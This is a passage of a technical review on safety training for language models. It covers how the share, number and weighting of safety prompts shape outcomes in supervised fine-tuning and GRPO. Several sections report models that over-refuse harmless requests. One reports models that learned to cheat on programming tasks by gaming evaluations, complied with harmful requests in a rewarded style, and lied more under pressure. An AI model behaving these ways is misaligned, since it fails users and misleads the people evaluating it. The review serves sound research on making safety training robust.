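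A 10% safety share can mean 100,000 examples in one dataset and eight in another. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 80 examples, in 20 steps of four. On harmful prompts, the model learned only to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first". When half the examples were harmful prompts and half were mathematics, harmful responses on a BeaverTails test fell from 36.2% to 7.7%. Results were about as good with eight harmful prompts, a 10% share, and changed little as the share rose from 10% to 100%.

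This result is impressive, but it is weak evidence of what share of safety data other methods need, because the model only had to learn one short phrase and could then use its existing reasoning ability.

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. One is the safety share f, another is the number of different safety examples N, and the third is the number of passes E that training makes over them. Together with the batch size B and the number of steps T, they determine how many times training presents a safety example:

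N · E = f · B · T

Extra passes over the whole training mix show the model the safety examples more times without changing their share of the mix. Duplicating the safety examples increases both the number of times the model sees them and their share, much like giving them a heavier weight in the loss, but it adds no new requests. Removing ordinary examples raises the share without changing how many times the model sees the safety examples.

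Most experiments change several of these at once.

| Experiment | Safety share | Safety examples | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0–10% | 0–100,000 | Ordinary examples |
| Pham and colleagues | 0–4.8% | 0–1,000 | Ordinary examples |
| Fang, Zhou and Chen | 0–30% | 0 to about 3,000 | Total |
| Jeung and colleagues | 10–100% | 8–80 | Total |
| Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues | 10–80% | 1,000 | Safety examples |

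In the first two, the share and the number of safety examples rise together, so the improvement could come from either. When the total number of examples is fixed, a larger safety share also means less training on the task, which might itself reduce the damage to safety.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues isolated the effect of diluting safety examples with ordinary ones better than the other studies did. They kept the same 1,000 safety examples and cut the ordinary ones from 9,000 to 250, which raised the safety share from 10% to 80%. Safety right after training improved somewhat as the share rose, but not at the highest shares. Retention of safety after further training on harmless data improved faster. Usefulness declined, perhaps partly because the model saw so few ordinary examples. Dilution therefore does weaken safety training, and measuring safety only right after training understates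 the effect.

None of these experiments varied the number of passes while holding the other quantities fixed. Theory suggests that repetition has a limit, because more passes average out the randomness of the batches but can't correct for an unrepresentative dataset. With N distinct examples, the average gradient over the dataset has a signal-to-noise ratio of about √N · m/s_s, where m and s_s are the mean and standard deviation of the safety gradient across examples. If m is a tenth of s_s, the ratio is 1 for 100 examples and 3.2 for 1,000.

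### Rare categories of harm

The number of different examples matters most for uncommon kinds of harm. If a category makes up 1% of a safety dataset, a random selection of 72 examples has a 49% chance of containing none from that category. That is roughly how many examples a 1% share of safety data meant for one of the mathematics tasks in *DataRx*. With 150 examples the chance falls to 22%, and with 1,000 the selection contains ten from the category on average. If the selection contains none, the model may still generalize from other categories, but it isn't trained directly on the missing one.

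The resulting failures can easily go unnoticed in an average harm score. If the category also makes up 1% of the test prompts, a rise in its failure rate from 10% to 90% raises the average by 0.8 points, which can be less than the random variation between runs.

An average can hide a high failure rate even on common types of attack. Before Fang, Zhou and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5, it gave harmful answers 12.4% of the time on average across four test sets. The rate was below 1% on two of them, 6.5% on the third and 41.5% on WildJailbreak, which uses disguised requests.

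Pham and colleagues used a language model to label the harm categories in their safety dataset, then drew equal numbers of examples from each. With 150 examples, this lowered the attack success rate from 27.4% to 23.4%, and results varied less between selections. Also restricting the selection to refusals of harmful requests lowered the rate to 20.4%. With 350 examples, balancing the categories alone made almost no difference.

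This fits the idea that random selection leaves gaps mainly when the selection is small. But the comparison used average scores, so it doesn't show how much the rarest categories gained. Measuring that would require a separate failure rate for each category, with enough prompts in each. With 50 prompts in a category and a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

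### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The supervised results are good evidence that a model can learn from safety examples while ordinary ones outnumber them by 80 to 1. Interference between tasks may even be a bigger problem in supervised training, where Zhu and colleagues found much more overlap between the updates for different tasks than they did after GRPO. Reinforcement learning probably also needs safety examples that cover many kinds of harm, and checks for over-refusal.

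The percentages don't carry over, because a demonstration and a group of rollouts provide different signals. Let z again be the log-odds of a safe answer to one prompt. Making a safe demonstration more likely pushes z up in proportion to

d(log p)/dz = 1 − p = q

The expected policy gradient is instead p · q. When the model fails 99% of the time, the demonstration gives a push 100 times as large. When it fails 1% of the time, the two are almost equal on average, but the demonstration delivers its small push on every presentation. A group of eight rollouts provides a signal only 7.7% of the time. (Real demonstrations also teach particular wording, so they usually produce some gradient even when the model is already safe.)

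Chen and colleagues found that some groups contain no safe rollouts. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, whose method learns from pairs of better and worse answers, took 10,813 prompts and sampled 50 answers to each from three models with little or no safety training. For two of the models, about 11.5% of the prompts had no answer that passed their safety scorer, and for the third it was 34.4%, so they had to discard these prompts. Groups of 8 or 16 answers to these prompts would usually contain no safe one either, but supervised training could still use a safe answer from another source.

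Difficult examples are valuable in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues paired every harmful prompt with the same refusal, so that only the prompts differed. Training on prompts the models had originally answered unsafely made all three models safer than training on prompts they already refused. In reinforcement learning, however, a prompt can be too difficult, because the model must sometimes produce a safe answer itself in order to learn from it.

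Bad reference answers are a problem only for supervised training. The corresponding problem in reinforcement learning is errors by the safety judge. A second supervised pass shows the model the same answers again, while a second reinforcement-learning pass samples new answers from the updated model. These can reveal new failures, but the requests stay the same.

The number of informative presentations is therefore a more useful comparison than the safety share. Pham and colleagues used 250 safety examples and three passes, which gave their model 750 safe answers to imitate. In GRPO with groups of eight and pass-or-fail rewards, 750 presentations of safety prompts would yield about 744 informative groups if the model failed 50% of the time, but only about 58 if it failed 1% of the time.

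## Reinforcement-learning runs with a small share of safety prompts

The cleanest test would train the same model several times, changing only the share of safety prompts (to, say, 1%, 5% and 20%), and measure the model's safety and gradient noise each time. None of the studies reviewed here did this. One varied the share of harmful prompts between 10% and 90%, and Reflection held safety tasks at 5% in the Beam run. Other studies left out safety prompts or paired a safety reward with an opposing one.

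### Varying the share of harmful prompts

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used a method they call TARS to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason about safety before it answers. After a light supervised stage, they ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts with groups of eight responses. They did this five times, with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the total.

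For harmful prompts, an automatic moderation tool rated each answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. The reward was 1 if the highest rating was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating. For harmless prompts, a general reward model scored how well the answer did the task. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests, and the other half only sounded dangerous.

The team then attacked each model in four ways, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, and measured over-refusal on XSTest. As the harmful share rose, the models resisted more attacks but refused more harmless requests, and their reasoning got shorter. The model trained with 10% harmful prompts answered the most harmless requests, and the one trained with 90% answered the fewest. In supervised fine-tuning on the same five mixes, changing the harmful share barely affected safety.

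This is the best available evidence on shares, but we can learn little from it about safety prompts that are rare in the whole mix. The harmless requests that sound dangerous are also meant to teach safe behaviour, so they count towards the safety share.

| Harmful share | Harmful prompts | Harmless but alarming | Ordinary | Safety share f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 900 | 900 | 55% |
| 30% | 600 | 700 | 700 | 65% |
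| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 75% |
| 70% | 1,400 | 300 | 300 | 85% |
| 90% | 1,800 | 100 | 100 | 95% |

So the experiment mainly varied the balance between harmful and harmless prompts, and safety prompts were always in the majority.

Gradient noise isn't needed to explain the trend either. The reward on harmless prompts favoured answering over refusing, so at a harmful share of 10%, nine prompts pushed the model towards answering for every one that might push it towards refusing. Exact gradients would also have made the model less cautious.

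The 10% run had fairly good conditions for learning. It presented harmful prompts 600 times over three passes through the data. About 40% of the harmful prompts in the pool came from automated attacks aimed at the supervised model's weak points, so many groups probably contained failures. With pass-or-fail rewards, about 565 of the 600 groups would be informative if the model failed on 30% of rollouts, but only about 46 would be if it failed on 1%.

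When Kim and colleagues ran the supervised stage before GRPO for longer and at a higher learning rate, the model's answers became less varied, and the same GRPO recipe then gave a worse trade-off between safety and over-refusal. This fits the earlier point that GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers.

### When every prompt was harmful

In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained the model using only harmful prompts and only the safety reward. The reward quickly levelled off, the responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests too.

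The reward allowed this collapse because it counted a blank response, an irrelevant remark and a careful explanation of why a request is dangerous as equally safe, so nothing encouraged the model to keep reasoning. Mixing in harmless prompts with their own reward prevented the collapse, as did scoring the answers to harmful prompts with the general reward model. The two methods gave similar trade-offs, although mixing covered a wider range of them.

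Safety prompts weren't rare in those runs, and there were no ordinary prompts to dilute them. Safety training can therefore go wrong even without dilution. A developer who raises the safety share to overcome noise also has to keep enough harmless prompts in the mix.

### What happened at 5% in Beam

Reflection trained Beam's safety behaviour in a separate model, the "alignment teacher", and the 5% share applies to that model's reinforcement learning. A later stage, called *distillation*, combined this teacher with another specialized in reasoning and agentic tasks. The final model generated responses and learned to match one teacher's probabilities for each next token.

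The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the results as relative changes. During reinforcement learning, the rate of refusing or steering away from harmful requests rose by 8.3%, while the rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation, the first rate fell by 4.4% and the second rose by 9.9%.

Working backwards from the finished model's scores gives approximate scores for each stage, assuming that all the figures refer to the same test and that each change is relative to the previous stage.

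| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| After distillation | 88.9% | 81.5% |

On these figures, reinforcement learning cut the failure rate on harmful requests from about 14% to 7%, and distillation then reversed a little over half of that gain. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17% to 26% after reinforcement learning, then fell to 18.5% after distillation.

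A 5% share was therefore enough for a substantial change. Reflection didn't report a run without safety tasks, so other parts of the mix may have contributed. But they are unlikely to explain the rise in refusals, since they mostly rewarded useful answers and the helpfulness reward explicitly penalized unwarranted refusals.

Reflection saw over-refusal rise consistently across its training iterations, which points to a bias. Random noise would have raised it in some iterations and lowered it in others. The most obvious candidate is the five-to-one ratio of harmful to harmless safety prompts. On its own, a rise in over-refusal would also be expected if the rarest safety prompts were the hardest to learn from, since harmless ones made up less than 1% of the mix.

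The outcome also depended on the model. In early iterations, Reflection used the same data and recipe to train two teachers, one with 100 billion parameters and one with 501 billion. The larger one over-refused about half as often, but its score on harmful requests was 3.1% lower. The same share of safety prompts will therefore not give the same result for every model.

### A component with an even smaller share

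One component of the same run, only about 3% of the mix, taught the model to answer factual questions when it knew the answer and to abstain otherwise. A correct answer received a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the model had a better than even chance of being right.

Reflection took care to make this small share informative. Its supervised data included examples of abstaining, because the model rarely abstained on its own and GRPO cannot reinforce behaviour that never appears. It then sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions on which all 16 earned the same reward. It sorted the remaining questions into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each band.

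During training, the model made confident errors on held-out questions less often, while its accuracy on questions it knew stayed roughly constant. Before reinforcement learning, longer reasoning made the model more likely to guess. At a high reasoning setting, it wrongly answered 41% of the test questions on which it had abstained at a low setting. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 12%.

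This suggests that a model can learn a specific behaviour from 3% of the mix when most groups are informative, although the component was not safety training in the usual sense and there was no comparison run without it. Refusing harmful requests may be harder to teach this way if failures are very rare.

Reflection also tried to predict how much each reward would improve. Its formula for the rate of improvement is

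dR/dt = κη · σ_R

where R is the average reward, σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and κη is a single constant for the whole training recipe. The team fitted the constant on one run and measured σ_R before reinforcement learning began. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A prediction based only on the best reward among several samples had a correlation of 0.46.

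The formula has no term for gradient noise or for a component's share of the mix. If noise from other prompts had regularly overwhelmed the smaller components, the predictions would probably have been worse. But the correlation pools all the components and leaves about 38% of the variation unexplained, so the smaller ones could still have fallen short of their predictions. The result supports the view that variation within groups matters a great deal, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the safety share.

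### Training with no safety prompts

A small share of safety prompts has less to correct if training on other tasks doesn't erode safe behaviour. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming without safety prompts. The rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after this training, but it rose by 24.8 points for models that other teams had fine-tuned on worked mathematics solutions.

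The models differ in an important way that the average does not show. The next table gives the rates of harmful responses on the largest test set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails. "Instruct" models have already been trained as assistants.

| Starting model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
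| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Programming | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that gave harmful answers to most of these prompts. If every test prompt in the five sets is weighted equally, the rate of harmful responses fell by about 15 points in those two runs and rose by about 2.4 points in the other four.

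The largest increase was in the safest model, whose rate on BeaverTails rose by 5.8 points. That is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain it. The model's rates on the other four sets changed by no more than 2.5 points.

Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning. Two supervised models built from the same 32-billion-parameter starting point gave harmful answers to 27.5% and 50.3% of the BeaverTails prompts. The supervised models trained on different data from the reinforcement-learning model, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

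Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They divide responses into kinds, and they assume that training maximizes correctness minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy then gives kind k the probability

p*(k | x) ∝ p_ref(k | x) · exp(g_k / β)

where p_ref is its probability under the starting model, g_k is the chance that a response of that kind is correct, and β is the strength of the penalty. If safety and correctness are statistically independent across kinds of response, this reweighting leaves average safety unchanged. If they are related, the change is at most the size of the covariance between safety and the weights exp(g_k / β), divided by the average weight.

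The theorem's result depends mainly on the independence assumption. The theorem also treats each prompt separately, so it can't rule out the practical worry that updates from mathematics prompts alter the parameters that govern answers to harmful requests. The results for the instruct models suggest that this happens to a small extent.

A model can also lose safety that it gained from reinforcement learning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model for safety with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics under a range of settings. The more a model's output probabilities changed during fine-tuning, the more its safety reward fell, though larger models lost less. They then developed a modified GRPO that reduced the loss of safety under both supervised and reinforcement-learning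 fine-tuning, which implies that either kind of fine-tuning can reduce the safety gained from ordinary GRPO.

In a mixed run, safety prompts may need to offset a gradual loss of safety as well as teach something new. The Qwen results suggest that this loss is often a few points over a whole run, so a small share of safety prompts might offset it. None of the studies reviewed here compared shares between zero and 5%, so they don't show how small that share could be.

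### A safety reward against an opposing one

Mathematics prompts may be roughly neutral towards safety, but some training tasks accidentally reward bad behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a safety reward could stop a model from learning such behaviour. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a "constitution" of five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The last stage of this training was GRPO, with another model judging whether each answer followed the constitution.

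They then introduced two kinds of opposing reward. One rewarded compliance with harmful requests written in a particular style and penalized compliance with the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that style, up from 8%. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and about the same rate as the original model by step 120. When the constitution judge also scored some of the prompts during this training, their rate rose more slowly but still reached 65% by step 120.

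A model trained on a constitution without the rule about harm learned the harmful behaviour about as slowly, so the rule may not have caused the slowdown.

The other opposing reward came from programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Khursheed and colleagues mixed in questions about the constitution, and these questions accounted for about a quarter of the tokens in each step. Models trained with the questions cheated on new programming tasks as much as models trained without them.

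A quarter is five times Beam's safety share, so rarity probably doesn't explain this failure. Some of the questions were about not gaming a metric, but all were single-turn conversations, while the cheating happened in programming tasks with many steps. The model could satisfy both rewards by behaving differently in the two settings. Similarly, the original gpt-oss-20b learned to comply with the harmful requests in the rewarded style but still gave almost no harmful answers to plain requests.

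If the two rewards do act on the same behaviour, the earlier formula for expected movement implies that safety training makes no progress at f = 25% when the other prompts push back, on average, a third as hard as the safety prompts push forward, and at f = 5% when they push back only a nineteenth as hard. A small safety share is therefore much more vulnerable to opposing rewards, even without gradient noise.

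The constitution training also shows that a large share doesn't protect every kind of safe behaviour. Questions about the constitution made up 16 of the 58 prompts per step (16 of 56 for one version), and the judge checked answers to the other prompts too. Yet the rate of lying on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, fell in the supervised stages and then rose close to its original level during the reinforcement-learning stage. After that stage, two of the three models also took harmful actions in simulated office tasks more often than the original model did (9.6% and 6.5% of samples, against 2.4%).

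Khursheed and colleagues review earlier work with mixed results. In one case, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning for capabilities. In another, some effects of alignment training on documents disappeared during later training. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour may last longer when later rewards don't favour unsafe behaviour.

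### Keeping safe behaviour and learning it

Most of these runs started with models that already refused many harmful requests. Before reinforcement learning, the Beam teacher refused or redirected about 86% of them, and the constitution models, which had been through supervised training, gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of disguised requests. Such runs mainly test whether a small amount of safety training can preserve or refine safe behavior that a model already has.

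Models that start with low safety scores can also learn safe behaviour. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using prompts from the safety dataset STAR-1. Its safety score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and from 0.26 to 0.66 on AIR-Bench, which measures refusals of risky requests. Its accuracy on mathematics and science questions stayed the same or improved slightly.

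Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset raised the two safety scores to 0.76 and 0.59, so reinforcement learning did at least as well with the same prompts, without needing the dataset's reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started at 0.73 on AttaQ, and reinforcement learning raised its score by only 0.08.

Jia and colleagues didn't vary the safety share or mix in mathematics prompts, so their results don't show whether a weak model could learn as much from a 5% share. Their benchmarks also didn't test for over-refusal. Given what happened when Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts, some of the gain could have come from refusing too readily.

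Informative groups are most common when a model fails about half the time, so a model that starts out less safe can get either more or less signal from the safety prompts. A 5% share might therefore work better for a moderately unsafe model than for a very safe or very unsafe one.

### Variation between repeated runs

Kim and colleagues plot one model for each harmful share, so part of any difference between neighbouring shares may come from random choices made during training. One run per share isn't enough to separate this from the effect of the share itself.

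Confidence intervals often leave out variation between training runs. Reflection's intervals for comparisons between models come from resampling the test tasks, which accounts for the limited number of questions but, according to the report, not for this variation. Cho and colleagues' intervals, which come from comparing answers before and after training, have the same limitation. A narrow interval can therefore show that one particular model is safer than another without showing that the same training recipe would produce a safer model again.

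Measuring the effect of the share of safety prompts can take many repeated runs. Suppose safety scores from repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With one run at each of two shares, the difference in scores has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a real effect of 5 points would be easy to miss. Ten runs at each share would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points.

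Khursheed and colleagues repeated their opposing-reward training and reported averages over the repeats. In the programming experiment, the differences between two constitutions were no larger than the differences between repeats, but they would have looked more meaningful with one run each. However, the team trained each constitution into the model only once, so the repeats don't capture randomness in the earlier stages.

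Repeated runs would also help tell noise from bias. If a small safety share gives the safety prompts too little weight, or if training on other tasks works against learning from them, repeated runs should end up similarly unsafe. If gradient noise is the problem, the runs should differ more as the share falls. In the earlier model of a settled run, cutting the share from 50% to 5% would make the standard deviation between runs about 3.2 times as large with full overlap and leave it unchanged with no overlap.

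A researcher could therefore estimate the overlap k from the spread of final safety scores, without measuring the gradient of every prompt. All the runs would need to use the same safety prompts, because different small samples would add their own variation. The runs would also need to last long enough for safety scores to level off at both shares. Measuring gradient variance along the safety direction in the same runs would be a direct check, but none of the studies reviewed here both varied the safety share and measured gradient variance.

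## Weighting safety examples more heavily

If safety prompts have too little influence on a run, a developer can multiply each one's contribution to the update by an *importance weight*, w. With a weight of 10, one safety prompt counts as much as ten ordinary ones. This takes a line of code and no new data. But it usually makes the update noisier than drawing more safety prompts would, and it can't help with a prompt that produces no gradient.

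### Two uses of importance weights

In statistics, importance weights correct for a changed sampling rate. Suppose safety prompts are 5% of the mix, but the developer draws them 20% of the time. If each safety prompt gets a weight of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 and every other prompt gets a weight of 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19, the expected gradient is the same as it would be at the original 5% rate. Oversampling with these weights therefore changes the noise in the gradient without changing the training objective.

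Whether the noise falls depends on the prompts. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, give variance formulas for two groups of data. If the mean gradients are small compared with the noise, the variance for a true share f and a sampled share f′ is proportional to

f²·s_s² / f′ + (1 − f)²·s_o² / (1 − f′)

where s_s and s_o are again the standard deviations for safety prompts and other prompts. If the two are equal, drawing 20% safety prompts and correcting for it raises the variance by 14%. If safety prompts are five times as noisy as the others, it lowers the variance by 35%.

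Weights can also give safety a higher priority. The developer leaves the sampling alone and sets w above 1 for safety prompts, so training behaves as if their share of the mix were wf / (wf + 1 − f). This changes the objective, so the developer has to decide that safety deserves the extra weight. Drawing more safety prompts without correcting for it changes the objective in the same way and has the same expected gradient, but the noise is different.

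### Multiplying the loss or drawing more prompts

Take a batch of 256 prompts, five of them about safety, and give those five a weight of 10. They then carry 50 of the 301 units of weight, or 17%. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same noise, assuming that all prompts are equally noisy:

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 301² / (5 · 100 + 251) ≈ 121

So the weights make the batch as noisy as a batch less than half its size. If the developer instead samples prompts so that safety prompts make up the same 17%, the batch contains about 42 different safety prompts and keeps its effective size of 256.

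The next table extends the example to other weights. The last two columns give the signal-to-noise ratio of a single step along the safety direction, assuming that the tasks overlap fully and that the mean safety gradient is one-tenth of its standard deviation.

| Weight | Safety's share of the weight | Effective sample size | Ratio with weights | Ratio with more safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
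| 1 | 2% | 256 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 6% | 239 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 17% | 121 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 50% | 20 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

Weighting helps against noise from other prompts because it makes the safety signal larger relative to that noise. But the signal-to-noise ratio can't rise above 0.22, which is what the five safety prompts would give on their own. Most of the gain comes by a weight of 10, and going to 50 adds little while greatly reducing the effective sample size. If other prompts had no overlap with the safety direction, the ratio would be 0.22 at every weight.

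Large weights also limit the learning rate. An and colleagues studied a simple loss with two minima, in which the better minimum depends on a group that should count for 60% of the loss but supplies only 10% of the samples. Their stability conditions imply that training can stay near the better minimum at learning rates up to 2 if it draws that group 60% of the time. If it instead gives the group a weight of 6, the limit falls to about 0.33, because each sample from the group causes a step six times as long. In their simulation with a learning rate of 0.5, the weighted run soon jumped to the worse minimum.

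Resampling also did better than weighting in small neural networks trained with Adam. On bank-marketing data with about eight negative examples for every positive one, the average area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect) over ten runs was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with weighting and 0.952 with resampling.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, compared weighting the loss on rarer data with drawing that data more often in translation training. They trained one model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones, so Romanian was about 1% of the data. The variance of the gradient's length between batches was 2.25 when they weighted the Romanian loss and 0.62 when they drew Romanian more often. Drawing the rarer data more often led to faster learning in every comparison, although both methods eventually reached the same validation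 loss.

Their theoretical measure of the extra variance is the batch size divided by the effective sample size, so it ignores differences in gradient size. An and colleagues' formulas include these differences and allow an exception. Weighting is the less noisy method if the variance of the ordinary prompts' gradients is more than w times that of the safety prompts' gradients. That could happen when failures are very rare and most safety groups contribute nothing. Even then, the safety part of the update comes from five prompts rather than 42, which makes its variance about 8.5 times as large.

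Adam and gradient clipping further reduce the effect of weighting safety prompts more heavily. Because Adam rescales updates, the extra weight has almost no effect on parameters that only safety prompts influence, though it works roughly as intended on parameters shared with other prompts. A heavily weighted prompt is also more likely to push the gradient over the clipping threshold.

### When the safety groups have no gradient

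Weighting has no effect on a zero-advantage group. In the earlier example with five safety prompts per step and a 1% failure rate, a weight of 10 makes the occasional informative safety group count ten times as much, but two-thirds of steps still have no such group. With 42 safety prompts per step, only about 3% of steps have none, and the average step has more than three.

Group normalization cancels any constant factor on the rewards, so developers who use it must apply the weight to the advantages or the loss instead.

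### Weights in networks that fit their training data

Research on image and text classifiers raised a different doubt, that the effect of weights may fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data, networks with very different weights made similar predictions. Removing examples of one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect.

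This happens because a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade one class against another. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theory of this. For a linear classifier on separable data, training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Giving a data point a weight of 3 is like including it three times, which doesn't move that boundary. The same reasoning applies to drawing a few examples repeatedly, so only different examples change where the boundary ends up.

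*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. The usual cross-entropy loss falls exponentially as the model becomes more confident. With a loss that falls more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

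These results matter less for fine-tuning, which usually stops early. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to stabilize, whereas developers usually make three or four. But in reinforcement learning, weights also stop having an effect once the model answers every training prompt safely, because all the safety groups then have zero advantage. Weights can therefore speed up learning and settle conflicts between tasks, but they can't make the model safer on prompts unlike those in the training set.

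Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed how large that gap can be in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their method, group DRO, trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, which amounts to adjusting the groups' weights during training. One task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples were blond men.

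| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large parameters | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Without the penalty or early stopping, both methods classified almost every training photograph of the worst group correctly but misclassified most new ones. Group DRO therefore had almost no training errors left to correct. The extra weight helped only when the penalty (a form of *regularization*) stopped the network from memorizing the rare examples. The penalty did not help the rare group without group DRO. On a language task with BERT, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

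### Sampling rare events on purpose

Reinforcement-learning researchers met the problem of rare failures long before language models. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, considered a simulator in which a disaster happens with a small known probability ε. They raise the probability to ε̂ so that disasters happen often, then correct with weights:

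- ε / ε̂ for steps with a disaster
- (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) for all other steps

The expected result is the same as with the true probability. The algorithm also adjusts ε̂ as it runs, so that disasters appear in proportion to how much they contribute to the total reward or penalty.

Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on estimating the long-run value of a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten cities. Each link failed about once every 1,460 days, and each failure was very expensive. The algorithm settled on simulating a failure of each link about every 54 days. Its estimates converged quickly, while the standard method's varied widely and converged slowly. In a smaller test with ε = 0.001, the algorithm beat the standard method even though the standard method got 2,300 simulated steps for each of the algorithm's.

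Their method evaluates a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same kind of weights while learning a policy for moving services between servers that can fail.

The method works well for rare safety prompts, because developers decide how often to draw them, but poorly for rare failures on those prompts. Frank and colleagues assume that disasters happen independently of what the agent does, whereas the model itself produces an unsafe answer, so developers can't make it more frequent by changing a setting. They could sample from an altered model that fails more often and weight each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. But that ratio is a product over tokens. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer 5% less probability than the altered model does, the weight is about 0.00004, and the answer has almost no effect on training.

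Full correction also restores the original priorities. In the network example, the reward already reflected how serious a failure was, so a rare failure still mattered after the correction. With pass-or-fail safety rewards, a dangerous answer is penalized no more than a wrong algebra answer. A developer who thinks dangerous answers should count for more would have to correct only partly or raise the penalty for them.

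### Drawing prompts by how much their rewards vary

IS-GRPO, by Ge and colleagues, applies importance sampling to GRPO. It draws each prompt with probability proportional to its reward standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It then makes GRPO's usual update, which divides by that standard deviation. On average the two factors cancel, so the expected update points along the gradient of the plain average reward. IS-GRPO has the advantage of using few rollouts on prompts that the model always or never solves.

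The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of the 256 mathematics problems it was trained on. Late in training, accuracy on these problems was 87.1% with IS-GRPO, 85.9% with ordinary GRPO and 86.1% with the version without the division, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.6 points. IS-GRPO's lead over the version without the division was larger early on, at 3.5 points after 50 steps. These are small gains on training problems, but they came from choosing better prompts rather than generating more rollouts.

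Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare failures some extra weight. IS-GRPO's sampling cancels that extra weight, which is a drawback for safety.

The practical version draws prompts with rare failures even less often than the exact rule does. Each prompt's true standard deviation is unknown, so the method keeps a running estimate that starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards the latest group's value each time it draws the prompt. For a prompt with a 1% failure rate, 92% of groups of eight have no failure and move the estimate towards zero. The estimate averages about 0.026 over draws, against a true value of 0.1, while the estimate for an evenly split prompt averages about 0.46. Training would therefore draw the prompt with rare failures at most an eighteenth as often as the evenly split one, compared with a fifth as often under the exact rule. If training on other tasks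 later eroded safe behaviour on that prompt, few rollouts would reveal it. A minimum sampling rate for safety prompts would reduce this risk.

### Weights for rare domains in GRPO

*DISCO*, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed for unbalanced data, multiplies each reward by two weights, one based on how common the prompt's domain is and the other on how difficult the prompt is. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation because that would cancel the weights.

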